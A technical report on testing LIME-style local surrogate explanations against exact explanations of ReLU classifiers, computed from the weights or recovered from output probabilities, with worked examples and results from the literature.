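# Testing local surrogate explanations of neural classifiers against exact explanations

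## What a local surrogate explanation is

A local surrogate explanation uses a second, much simpler model to explain one prediction of a machine-learning classifier. Suppose a network has labelled a patient's record "flu" and a doctor wants to know why. A program makes many altered copies of the record, collects the network's output for each, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to those outputs. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. In this example, the sneeze and the headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the classifier's outputs, not access to its internal workings.

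A surrogate can be a bad approximation of the classifier. For most classifiers this is hard to check, because the true explanation is unavailable. Networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, are an exception. Such a network is exactly linear around almost any input, and a short calculation gives its local weights, which can then be compared with the surrogate's.

### From features to probabilities

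A neural classifier is a function. Its input $x$ is a list of numbers, the features: laboratory values, pixel intensities, word counts. The network passes them through layers of simple units and ends with one score for each class, the logit. Write $s_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{s_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x)}}$$

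The exponentials make every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. Adding the same constant to all the logits changes nothing, since the constant cancels between numerator and denominator. Only differences between logits matter. For two classes $a$ and $b$ the shared denominator drops out of the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

$$\log \frac{p_a(x)}{p_b(x)} = s_a(x) - s_b(x)$$

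The difference between the logits of $a$ and $b$ is the log-odds of $a$ against $b$. With two classes and logits of 2 and 0, the log-odds are 2 and the probability of the first class is about 0.88.

The same change in log-odds can change the probability by very different amounts. Raising the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising them from 10 to 11 adds only about 0.00003. The second case is called saturation. The probability is so close to 1 that it barely changes with the input, although the logits change as much as before. A feature can therefore have a large weight in the log-odds and almost none in the probability. LIME, as Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, fits its surrogate to the probability.

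### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first replaces the classifier's features with interpretable ones, each either present (1) or absent (0). For text, an interpretable feature is a word. For an image, it is a superpixel, which is a contiguous patch of similar pixels. For a table, it is usually a quantile bin. LIME divides each numerical column into quarters of the training data, and the feature "age" equals 1 when a record's age falls in the same quarter as the patient's. Every feature is present in the input being explained, so that input becomes a row of ones.

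LIME then creates perturbed samples by switching off some of the interpretable features at random and converting each result back into an input for the classifier, such as the sentence with words missing or the picture with patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every perturbed sample and records the probability of the class under study. When there are several classes, LIME repeats the fit for each one.

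Samples that resemble the original should count for more, so LIME gives each one a weight that falls with its distance from the input. Ribeiro and colleagues use an exponential kernel,

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $z$ is the perturbed sample, $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ the kernel width. A small width confines the fit to near copies of the input, and a very large one treats all samples alike.

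What remains is a regression. In its general form LIME looks for the simple model $g$, within some family $G$, that solves

$$\min_{g \in G}\; \bigl[\, L_x(g) + \Omega(g) \,\bigr]$$

Here $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and $L_x$ measures how far $g$ departs from the classifier's output $f$ near $x$. For linear surrogates, $g(z') = w \cdot z'$, the measure is the weighted squared loss

$$L_x(g) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

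with $z'$ the zeros and ones that describe the sample $z$. In the 2016 paper $\Omega$ is a hard limit: no more than $K$ features may have a non-zero weight. Solving that problem directly is intractable, so the paper approximates it in two stages. Lasso, a regression whose penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, selects $K$ features, and ordinary least squares then sets their weights.

The surrogate's weights are the explanation. A weight of 0.14 on a word means that removing the word lowers the surrogate's estimate of the class probability by 0.14.

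Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits that more sampling cannot remove. First, the interpretable features may be too coarse to capture the classifier's behaviour. For example, a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint across the whole picture, which the presence or absence of patches cannot express. Second, if the classifier is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

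### The settings behind the numbers

The software that most people run differs from the algorithm in the paper. The open-source LIME package, in its reference documentation, gives ridge regression as the default surrogate. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss,

$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - b - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $b$ is an intercept, and the package's source code sets $\lambda$ to 1. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero. How hard it pulls depends on the number of samples, because the loss grows with each sample and the penalty does not. Take a feature that is on in half of the samples, independent of the others, with all samples weighted equally. The penalty then shrinks its weight by about 0.4 per cent at 1,000 samples and by about 7 per cent at 50.

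The package's other defaults depend on the kind of data:

| Setting | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | quartile bin | word | superpixel |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine, times 100 | cosine |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 25 | 0.25 |
| Features in the explanation | up to 10 | up to 10 | in effect all |
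| Ridge penalty λ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the tabular width, the square root applies only to the number of columns, so a table with 16 columns gets a width of 3. The text and image widths are equivalent despite differing by a factor of 100, because the text version multiplies its distances by 100. The code also takes the square root of the exponential in the kernel, which is equivalent to using the paper's formula with $\sigma$ set to √2 times the stated width. Copying a width between the paper and the code without this conversion therefore changes the weights.

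The defaults also give substantial weight to samples far from the input. An image with half its patches hidden keeps a weight of about 0.50. In a table with quartile bins, the distance depends only on how many features fall in a different bin from the input's, and a sample that differs in every column keeps a weight of about 0.41, regardless of the number of columns. By default, tabular samples are also drawn from the training distribution rather than around the input. With binning on, the package picks each column's bin according to its frequency in the training data, then draws a value within that bin. With binning off, it draws from a normal distribution centred on the column's training mean, unless the user turns on `sample_around_instance`, which centres the draw on the input.

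Feature selection has also changed since the paper. To select the usual ten features, the package fits a lightly penalised ridge model to all the features and keeps the ten whose weight times value at the input is largest in absolute value. To select fewer than seven, it adds features one at a time, choosing whichever most improves the fit.

Other libraries implement LIME with different default settings. Xplique, an explanation toolkit, defaults to 150 samples, a ridge penalty of 2 and a kernel width of 45. Captum, a library for PyTorch models, defaults to 50 samples. DIANNA's *lime_image* wraps the original package but sets the image kernel width to 25 and the number of samples to 5,000. With the original cosine distance, which cannot exceed 1 here, a width of 25 gives every sample a weight above 0.999, so distance has almost no effect on the weighting. The 2016 paper mentions 5,000 samples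 when it reports running time and uses 15,000 in its simulated experiments. Because the settings vary this much, a claim that LIME did well or badly on a network means little without them.

### Three different ways to be right

People who ask whether a surrogate is any good may be asking about its outputs, its weights or its stability.

Prediction fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's outputs on stated inputs. It is the easiest property to measure because the classifier's outputs on the perturbed samples are already known. The package returns a fidelity score with every explanation (a weighted $R^2$, the share of variance that the surrogate accounts for). The documentation of ELI5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, warns that a high score may only mean that the generated samples are too easy and uniform, or that the weights have shrunk the neighbourhood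 to a region too small to be interesting.

Coefficient fidelity is how closely the surrogate's weights match the weights the classifier applies at that input. Readers of the explanation usually assume that they match. Measuring it requires the classifier's own weights, with both sets in the same units. A LIME weight on "age is in the same quartile" can be compared with a network's weight per year of age only after a conversion or with LIME's binning turned off.

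Run-to-run consistency is agreement between explanations of the same input computed from different random samples. Neighbour consistency, agreement between the explanations of two similar inputs, is a separate property that a classifier can lack for good reasons. The package fixes no random seed by default, so two calls in a row draw different samples. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" and attribute this to the distance weighting. That argument is weak because weighting reduces the influence of distant samples, but the nearby ones are just as random and there are fewer of them.

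A surrogate can have excellent prediction fidelity and run-to-run consistency and still give weight to a feature that has no effect on the classifier. Suppose a classifier has two features, $a$ and $b$, and its log-odds are $2a$, so $b$ has no effect. Suppose also that $b$ equals $a$ in every perturbed sample, as when a table holds the same quantity in two columns. A linear surrogate fitted to the log-odds can then predict perfectly with $2a$, $2b$ or $a + b$, because all three are equal on every sample. Ridge regression returns $a + b$ on every run, apart from slight shrinkage, because that choice has the smallest sum of squared weights. The surrogate therefore gives half of its total weight to $b$.

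The pattern depends on the fitting rule. If the surrogate can use only one feature and ties are broken at random, one run yields $2a$, which is correct, and the next may yield $2b$, which is entirely wrong, even though both surrogates predict perfectly. Conversely, a surrogate with exactly the classifier's weights at the input will predict distant samples badly if the classifier is not linear between the input and those samples.

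LIME's tabular sampler draws each column independently, so it would avoid this problem, but it has others. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau, 2020) derives the values that LIME's coefficients converge to.

### Why an exact reference is needed

The main argument for LIME is that it can expose bad classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard non-neural classifier, to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The model was at fault in this case. The training data supported this reading, since "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

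Another experiment used a deliberately poor classifier of wolves and huskies, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Both demonstrations could be checked independently, the newsgroup case with a word count and the husky case because the experimenters had planted the flaw themselves. An ordinary user has neither check. If the explanation of a medical prediction gives a large weight to an irrelevant column, the network may really depend on that column, or the surrogate may have produced the weight through its sampling, kernel or penalty. The bar chart looks the same in both cases, but the first requires retraining the network and the second requires repairing or discarding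 the explainer. A sensible-looking chart can also mislead, because a poor surrogate can hide a real flaw in the network. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) say in their survey of the field, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that explanations from methods applied after training may not follow the true rationale of the prediction.

A user cannot tell from the surrogate alone whether its explanation is correct. The surrogate in the duplicate-column example scores well on prediction and gives the same explanation when run again. Comparing it with a second approximate explainer helps little, because if the two disagree, the user cannot tell from the disagreement which one is wrong, and if they agree, they may share an error.

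A classifier whose own weights are available can settle this question. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers whose important features they knew in advance, but those were not neural networks. For a ReLU network, we can use the exact local classifier, which is the linear classifier that the network itself applies at the input. Computing it requires no random samples, kernel or penalty.

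## Computing the exact explanation of a ReLU classifier

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Both cases are linear, so the network is nonlinear only because different inputs switch different units on. Once we know which units are on at a given input, we can multiply out the layers to get a single linear formula for the logits. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) bases a method called OpenBox on this fact.

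### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two input features and two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

and let the log-odds of the first class against the second be

$$z = 3h_1 - h_2 - 1$$

At the input (1, 0.5) the sums entering the two units are 1.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so both units copy their sums, and we can substitute the sums for $h_1$ and $h_2$:

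$$z = 3(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) - 1 = 2x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$$

The log-odds at the input are 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95. The exact explanation is the pair of weights (2, 4), so a small increase in $x_2$ raises the log-odds twice as much as the same increase in $x_1$. Raising $x_2$ raises $h_1$, which has a positive weight, and lowers $h_2$, which has a negative weight, so both changes favor the first class. Raising $x_1$ raises both units, so the two effects partly cancel.

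The formula holds only while both units stay on. If $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, the second unit switches off and the weights become (3, 3). The two units have four on-off combinations, and in this network all four occur:

| Where | Units on | Log-odds | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ > x₂ | both | 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 1 | (2, 4) |
| x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₂ > x₁ | h₁ | 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 1 | (3, 3) |
| x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₁ > x₂ | h₂ | −x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (−1, 1) |
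| x₁ + x₂ < 0 and x₂ > x₁ | neither | −1 | (0, 0) |

The border nearest to the input is the line $x_1 = x_2$, which is $0.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.354$ away at its closest point, (0.75, 0.75). The other border, $x_1 + x_2 = 0$, is 1.061 away. So the weights are exactly (2, 4) at every point less than 0.354 from the input. At (0.75, 0.75) the first two formulas in the table both give 3.5, because the log-odds are continuous across a border even though the weights change abruptly there.

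### Substituting layer by layer

The same substitution works at any depth and for any hidden unit with a piecewise linear activation function. Suppose the function $f$ has $k$ pieces, with $f(u) = r_q u + t_q$ for $u$ in the interval $I_q$. ReLU has two pieces, with slopes 1 and 0 and both intercepts zero. The activation pattern, which Chu and colleagues call the configuration, is the list of which piece each hidden unit uses at a given input.

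Let the network have $L$ hidden layers. Write $V_l$ and $v_l$ for the weight matrix and bias vector of layer $l$, and $u_l$ for the vector of sums entering its units. Then

$$u_1 = V_1 x + v_1, \qquad u_{l+1} = V_{l+1} f(u_l) + v_{l+1}$$

and the last of these vectors, $u_{L+1}$, holds the logits $s(x)$.

Now run one input through the network and note the piece that each unit uses. Put the slopes for layer $l$ on the diagonal of a matrix $R_l$ and the intercepts in a vector $t_l$, so that $f(u_l) = R_l u_l + t_l$ at this input. Suppose that $u_l$ is already a linear function of the input, $u_l = A_l x + a_l$. This is true of the first layer, with $A_1 = V_1$ and $a_1 = v_1$. Substituting it into the next layer gives another linear function, with

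$$A_{l+1} = V_{l+1} R_l A_l, \qquad a_{l+1} = V_{l+1}(R_l a_l + t_l) + v_{l+1}$$

Repeating the step up to the logits yields

$$s(x) = Wx + b, \qquad W = V_{L+1} R_L V_L \cdots R_1 V_1$$

where $b = a_{L+1}$. The matrix $W$ has one row for each class and one column for each feature.

After training, the layer weights no longer change. The only parts of $W$ and $b$ that depend on the input are the slopes and intercepts, and these depend on it only through the activation pattern. Two inputs with the same pattern therefore have the same $W$ and $b$, however far apart they are. For ReLU units, $R_l$ has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off, so it simply deletes the units that are off. In the worked network,

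$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

and changing the lower 1 in the middle matrix to 0 gives (3, 3).

Two years later, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues derived the same product for ReLU networks in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020), under the name "unwrapping". Villani and McBurney extended it to convolutional and graph networks in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023). The shared weights of these networks fit into one large, repetitive matrix per layer. The common image classifiers VGG and ResNet also qualify, according to Cong, Chu and colleagues in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (2019). Networks that multiply the outputs of two layers together do not qualify, because the substitution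 then leaves products of features.

### Inputs with the same pattern form a convex region

Chu and colleagues prove that the inputs sharing an activation pattern form a convex polytope, a set with flat sides and no dents. The proof goes through the layers in order. An input has a given pattern if every hidden unit's sum falls in the interval that the pattern specifies for that unit.

In the first layer the sums are $V_1 x + v_1$, which is linear for all inputs, so each unit's condition is one or two linear inequalities in $x$. Among the inputs that satisfy all of them, the slopes $R_1$ and intercepts $t_1$ are constant. The sums entering the second layer are therefore $A_2 x + a_2$ with $A_2$ and $a_2$ fixed, so the second layer's conditions are linear inequalities too. The same argument applies to each later hidden layer. The inputs with the pattern are therefore those that satisfy a finite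 list of linear inequalities, and they form a convex set.

With $N$ hidden units, the list has at most $2N$ inequalities. For ReLU it has exactly $N$, because each unit needs only one inequality to specify which side of zero its sum lies on. The regions may be unbounded, as all four are in the worked network, although "polytope" often implies a bounded shape.

The set of inputs that share an activation pattern is convex, so every point on the line segment between two such inputs has the same pattern, and the network is exactly linear along that segment.

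The matrices $A_l$ also locate the borders. Unit $i$ of a ReLU layer switches where its sum $u_{l,i}$ equals zero, and the distance from $x$ to that hyperplane is

$$\frac{|u_{l,i}(x)|}{\lVert A_{l,i} \rVert}$$

where $A_{l,i}$ is row $i$ of $A_l$. The smallest of these distances over all hidden units is the distance to the nearest border. In the worked network the two values are 1.5/√2 and 0.5/√2, the 1.061 and 0.354 found above.

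Many of the inequalities are redundant because the others already imply them. Chu and colleagues remove the redundant ones and use the coefficients of the rest to explain why an input belongs to its region. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, find the redundant inequalities by solving a small optimisation problem for each unit. The distance calculation can skip this step because a redundant inequality's hyperplane is never closer to the input than the region's nearest border.

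The explanation is ambiguous for an input exactly on a border. OpenBox treats a ReLU with a sum of exactly zero as off, while Sudjianto and colleagues define it as on. Both choices give the same logits but different weights. Borders have no volume, so an input with continuous random values almost never lands on one, but an input with round values can. For example, (1, 1) is on a border of the worked network.

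Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, use "activation region" for the inputs that share a pattern and "linear region" for a connected area in which the gradient does not jump. These can differ. If every unit in one layer is off, the output is constant whatever the earlier layers do, and several activation regions merge into one flat area that need not be convex. They also show that neighbouring activation regions usually have different gradients, so the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are normally close. This report instead uses "linear region" for the set of inputs with one pattern, which is the set for which the convexity proof holds.

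### The algorithm and its cost

For a single input the procedure is short:

1. Run the input through the network and record the piece that each hidden unit uses.
2. Compute $A_l$ and $a_l$ from the first layer to the logits.
3. Return $W$ and $b$, together with the inequalities that bound the region.

OpenBox repeats this over the training data, skipping the second step when a pattern is already stored. The result is a list of linear classifiers, each with the region where it applies. A later input with a new pattern adds an entry to the list.

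Chu and colleagues measure the cost in multiplications. With $n_0$ features, hidden layers of $n_1, \dots, n_L$ units and $n_{L+1}$ classes, recording the pattern takes

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} n_l\, n_{l-1}$$

multiplications, and computing the classifier and its borders takes

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} n_{l+1}\, n_l\, (n_0 + 1)$$

The image networks have 784 pixels as features, hidden layers of 8 and 2 units, and two classes, so computing the pattern takes 6,288 multiplications and computing the classifier takes 15,700. If the hidden layers stay the same size, the total computation grows at most in proportion to the number of training inputs times the number of features.

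The order of multiplication matters in larger networks. With 784 features, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, working from the input towards the logits takes about 793 million multiplications. Working from the logits back towards the input gives the same $W$ but needs only about 18 million, because the intermediate matrix has only ten rows. The advantage of the first order is that it also produces every $A_l$, and so gives the borders.

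Automatic differentiation in any deep-learning library uses the second order, so nobody has to write the recursion by hand. The logits equal $Wx + b$ throughout the region, so $W$ is their Jacobian, the matrix of their first derivatives with respect to the features at $x$. The user puts the network in evaluation mode, which turns off dropout and freezes batch normalisation, and computes the gradient of $s_a(x) - s_b(x)$ with respect to $x$. One backward pass returns the exact explanation for that pair of classes.

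The gradient must be that of the network's output before the softmax. For two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ equals the weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so in the worked example it is about (0.09, 0.18) instead of (2, 4).

The offset is $b = s(x) - Wx$. This choice makes $Wx + b$ equal $s(x)$ for any $W$, so a test of the formula needs a second input with the same activation pattern. The input (2, 1) switches on both units of the worked network. At that input, the local formula gives 2·2 + 4·1 − 1 = 7, and the network gives 3·3 − 1 − 1 = 7.

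### Why the explanation has to compare classes

Chu and colleagues use row $c$ of $W$ as the explanation for class $c$. A single row is an unreliable reference because part of it has no effect on any prediction.

A shift common to all the logits cancels in the softmax even if its size varies with the input. For any function $m(x)$,

$$\frac{e^{s_c(x) + m(x)}}{\sum_j e^{s_j(x) + m(x)}} = \frac{e^{m(x)}\, e^{s_c(x)}}{e^{m(x)} \sum_j e^{s_j(x)}} = p_c(x)$$

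The probabilities stay the same at every input, but the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of $m$. Suppose the worked network has two logits, $z$ for the first class and 0 for the second, and we subtract $4x_2$ from both. The first class's row at (1, 0.5) changes from (2, 4) to (2, 0), so $x_2$ now appears irrelevant. The difference between the two rows is still (2, 4).

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They added the same term to every logit, equal to ten times the summed activity of the units at the upper-left position of the last pooling layer. They then ran Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to draw a heat map of the important parts of an image. The heat map moved to the upper-left corner when it was computed from a logit, for both the soccer ball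 and maze classes, but stayed in place when it was computed from a probability.

Training does not remove a term shared by all the logits. The training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so its derivative with respect to the shared term is zero, as Lerma and Lucas show. Because training does not favor one shared term over another, even a network that nobody has tampered with can have one, and a single row of $W$ will include it.

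Lerma and Lucas conclude that the gradient of the probability is the safer quantity. A difference between logits avoids the problem as well, since the shared term cancels, and it does not shrink when the probability saturates. Cong and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the authors of OpenBox, define the explanation in this way. Writing $W_c$ for the weights of class $c$, they set

$$D(c,c') = W_c - W_{c'}$$

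These are the weights of the log-odds of $c$ against $c'$, because within the region

$$\log \frac{p_c(x)}{p_{c'}(x)} = D(c,c') \cdot x + b_c - b_{c'}$$

A positive entry in $D(c,c')$ means that raising the feature favours $c$ over $c'$. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the local boundary between the two classes.

For more than two classes they average over all the rivals. With $C$ classes,

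$$D(c) = \frac{1}{C-1} \sum_{c' \neq c} D(c,c')$$

which works out as $\frac{C}{C-1}$ times the difference between $W_c$ and the mean of all the classes' weights. A shared term cancels here too. With two classes, $D(c)$ and $D(c,c')$ are the same thing.

The average needs more care than Cong and colleagues give it. They describe a positive entry in $D(c)$ as supporting $c$ over any other class, but it supports $c$ only on average. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1 for class $c$, 3 for one rival and −1 for another. The pairwise differences are −2 and 2, so their average is zero, although the feature matters in both comparisons. The average also counts every rival equally, including those with almost no chance of being chosen. The gradient of the probability weights them differently,

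$$\nabla p_c = p_c \sum_{c' \neq c} p_{c'}\, D(c,c')$$

so that likely rivals count for more. When the question is why the network chose one class rather than the runner-up, $D(c,c')$ for those two classes answers it directly. Whichever version a test uses, the surrogate has to estimate the same quantity. A surrogate fitted to one class's probability is not an estimate of $D(c,c')$, even with perfect sampling.

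### How many regions a network has

The forward pass identifies the region that contains the input, so explaining one prediction does not require listing all the regions. The number of regions still matters for a surrogate, because the weights change at each border its samples cross.

A network with $N$ ReLU units has up to $2^N$ activation patterns. Chu and colleagues and Sudjianto and colleagues counted the patterns that occur in their training data. Two of Sudjianto and colleagues' networks, chirp wave and Boston housing, predict a number rather than a class, but this does not change how the patterns are counted.

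| Network | Features | Hidden layers | Patterns found | Conceivable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues: ankle boots or bags | 784 | 8, 2 | 78 | 1,024 |
| Chu and colleagues: coats or pullovers | 784 | 8, 2 | 23 | 1,024 |
| Chu and colleagues: synthetic points | 2 | 4, 16, 2 | 266 | 4.2 million |
| Sudjianto and colleagues: chirp wave | 1 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 64 | 2¹⁶⁰ |
| Sudjianto and colleagues: noisy circles | 2 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 530 | 2¹⁶⁰ |
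| Sudjianto and colleagues: Boston housing | 13 | 20, 20 | 155 | 2⁴⁰ |
| Sudjianto and colleagues: FICO credit | 35 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 7,423 | 2¹⁶⁰ |
| Sudjianto and colleagues: home loans | 55 | 5, 5 | 62 | 1,024 |

The last two columns exaggerate the gap between the counts and the maximum. The counts are lower bounds because they leave out regions that contain no training input, and the maximum is often impossible to reach. In the synthetic network, the four units of the first layer divide a plane with four lines, which make at most 11 pieces. The next 16 units can cut each piece into at most 137, and the last two can cut each of those into at most 4. The network can therefore have at most 11 × 137 × 4 = 6,028 patterns, rather than 4.2 million.

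In the image networks, geometry rules out very few activation patterns. Chu and colleagues attribute the low number of patterns used to strong correlations between units. They also trained versions of the networks with non-negative, sparse weights. The boots-and-bags version used only 3 patterns, and one of its regions held 7,988 of the 8,000 training images. A surrogate tested on such a network is compared with nearly a single linear model.

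The credit network, by contrast, has 7,423 regions for roughly 7,900 training records, so almost every applicant gets a separate set of weights. Sudjianto and colleagues report that 98.2 per cent of these regions contain a single record or only one class of outcome. When they merged neighbouring regions with similar weights and refitted a linear model to the data in each group, only one group remained, so the merged model was an ordinary logistic regression. Over 100 repetitions, the merged models did about as well as the original network on test data, with an average area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well a model ranks cases) of 0.805 against 0.800. The merged model may describe the data better, but because it was refitted, it no longer describes the network exactly.

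Full counts exist only for small networks. With one hidden layer of $m$ units and $n$ features, each unit contributes one flat border, and the number of regions is almost always

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{m}{i}$$

For 16 units and 4 features this gives 2,517, and Gaines and Bi found that number by exhaustive search. Deeper networks can have far more regions. *On the number of linear regions of deep neural networks* (Montúfar and colleagues, 2014) constructs networks whose region count grows polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, according to the summary in *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions of Ternary ReLU* (2025).

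Those networks are special constructions, and trained networks seem to stay well below the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick argue that when a randomly initialised network has far more units ($N$) than features ($n$), it has on average about $N^n/n!$ regions, whatever its depth. This gives 4,608 regions for 96 units and 2 features. They trained such a network to memorise random labels, which should favour having many regions, and the count changed by no more than a small constant factor.

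Gaines and Bi's exhaustive counts fit this estimate fairly well. Their trained networks with four hidden layers of 16 units had on average about 624,000 regions with 4 features and 5.0 million with 5, while the formula gives about 699,000 and 8.9 million. All of these are far below the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ conceivable patterns for 64 units. The estimate is less useful for images, where the features may outnumber the units. Hanin and Rolnick's bound is then $2^N$ again, the number of all conceivable patterns.

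Larger networks have too many regions to count in full. Gaines and Bi stopped their search at 8 million regions for a housing-price network with only 8 features and 128 units. Serra and Ramalingam instead estimate the total by sampling activation patterns in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018). Their method is much faster than exact counting and gives similar orders of magnitude.

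Gaines and Bi prove that a region in a fully connected ReLU network has on average at most $2n$ neighbours, regardless of the network's width and depth. In their experiments, regions that contained training data tended to have more than that. Hanin and Rolnick found that a straight line through the origin and a training image crossed roughly 96 regions in a handwritten-digit network with 96 hidden units.

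## Recovering the exact explanation from output probabilities alone

The calculations in the last section require the network's weights, but people who use a classifier through a web service see only the probabilities it returns for their inputs. Cong and colleagues show that these probabilities are enough if the classifier is piecewise linear. Their method, OpenAPI (unrelated to the web-interface standard of that name), recovers the same weight differences as the backward pass without access to the architecture or the activation pattern.

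### One equation from each query

Within the input's region, the log-odds of class $c$ against $c'$ equal $D \cdot x + B$, where $D$ is short for $D(c,c')$ and $B$ for $b_c - b_{c'}$. The user chooses $x$ and can compute the log-odds from the returned probabilities, so each query gives one linear equation. The unknowns are the $d$ entries of $D$, one per feature, and the constant $B$.

Thus $d+1$ queries in the region determine the exact explanation, provided that they do not all lie in one hyperplane. With two features, for example, three queries are enough if they do not lie on one line.

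Suppose a user can query the worked network but cannot see inside it. Three queries near the input (1, 0.5) return the following:

| Query | Probability of the first class | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.9526 | 3.0 |
| (1.1, 0.5) | 0.9608 | 3.2 |
| (1, 0.6) | 0.9677 | 3.4 |

Raising $x_1$ by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the log-odds, so its weight is 2. Raising $x_2$ by 0.1 adds 0.4, so its weight is 4. The constant is 3 − 2·1 − 4·0.5 = −1. These weights and the constant match those of the exact local classifier from the last section.

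OpenAPI draws its queries at random from a cube centred on the input. Cong and colleagues prove that the input and $d$ points drawn independently and uniformly from such a cube are in general position with probability 1. The first $d$ of these points span a flat of at most $d-1$ dimensions, which has no volume, so the next random point has zero probability of landing in it. The $d+1$ equations therefore have exactly one solution with probability 1.

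This was already a known attack on classifiers with a single region. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied logistic regression models using $d+1$ queries, or 41 on average. A ReLU network is harder because the user cannot see which queries fall in the same region as the input.

### Why d + 1 queries cannot reveal a mistake

Replacing the query (1, 0.6) with (0.5, 1) moves it across the border $x_1 = x_2$, into the region where the weights are (3, 3). The log-odds at the new point are 3.5. The three equations still have exactly one solution, with weights (2, 3) and constant −0.5. This solution reproduces all three probabilities exactly, but its weights don't match those of either region.

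The user gets no warning, because three equations in general position have a solution for three unknowns whatever the right-hand sides are. The fit uses all three equations, so none is left to check it.

Cong and colleagues prove that if any sampled point has a different local formula from the input's, the solution is wrong with probability 1 for at least one pair of classes. For the solution to be right, the input's formula would also have to give the correct log-odds at that point. Two different linear formulas agree on a hyperplane at most, and a random point almost never falls on it.

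The error can be of any size. With one stray query, the error in the weights has length $m/h$, where $m$ is the gap between the stray point's log-odds and the value that the input's formula gives there, and $h$ is the distance from the stray point to the hyperplane through the other $d$ points. At (0.5, 1), the formula gives 4 but the log-odds are 3.5, and the point is 0.5 away from the line through the other two queries, so the error is 1. A stray query at (0.3, 0.51) has a gap of only 0.21 but is 0.01 from that line, so the error is 21. The solution then has weights (2, −17), which reverses the sign of the more important feature's weight.

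### How one more query exposes it

One more query gives $d+2$ equations for $d+1$ unknowns, so the system is overdetermined. The network's log-odds at (1.1, 0.6) are 3.6. The correct solution predicts 2·1.1 + 4·0.6 − 1 = 3.6, so all four equations hold. The wrong solution, obtained with the stray query included, predicts 2·1.1 + 3·0.6 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the four equations have no common solution. The user then knows that the queries are not all in the same region, but not which one is the stray.

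Cong and colleagues prove in their main theorem that this check is reliable. If the $d+2$ equations for a pair of classes have a solution, then with probability 1 the solution is unique and equals the exact weights and constant at the input and at every sampled point.

To see why, suppose we leave out one sampled point. By the lemma, the remaining $d+1$ equations determine the solution, so the solution does not depend on the omitted point's location. If the omitted point has a different local formula, it can satisfy the solution's equation only if it lies where the two formulas agree, which is either a hyperplane or the empty set. The network has finitely many regions, so there are finitely many such hyperplanes, and with probability 1 a random point lies on none of them. The input itself is not sampled from the cube, so the proof assumes that it came from a continuous distribution.

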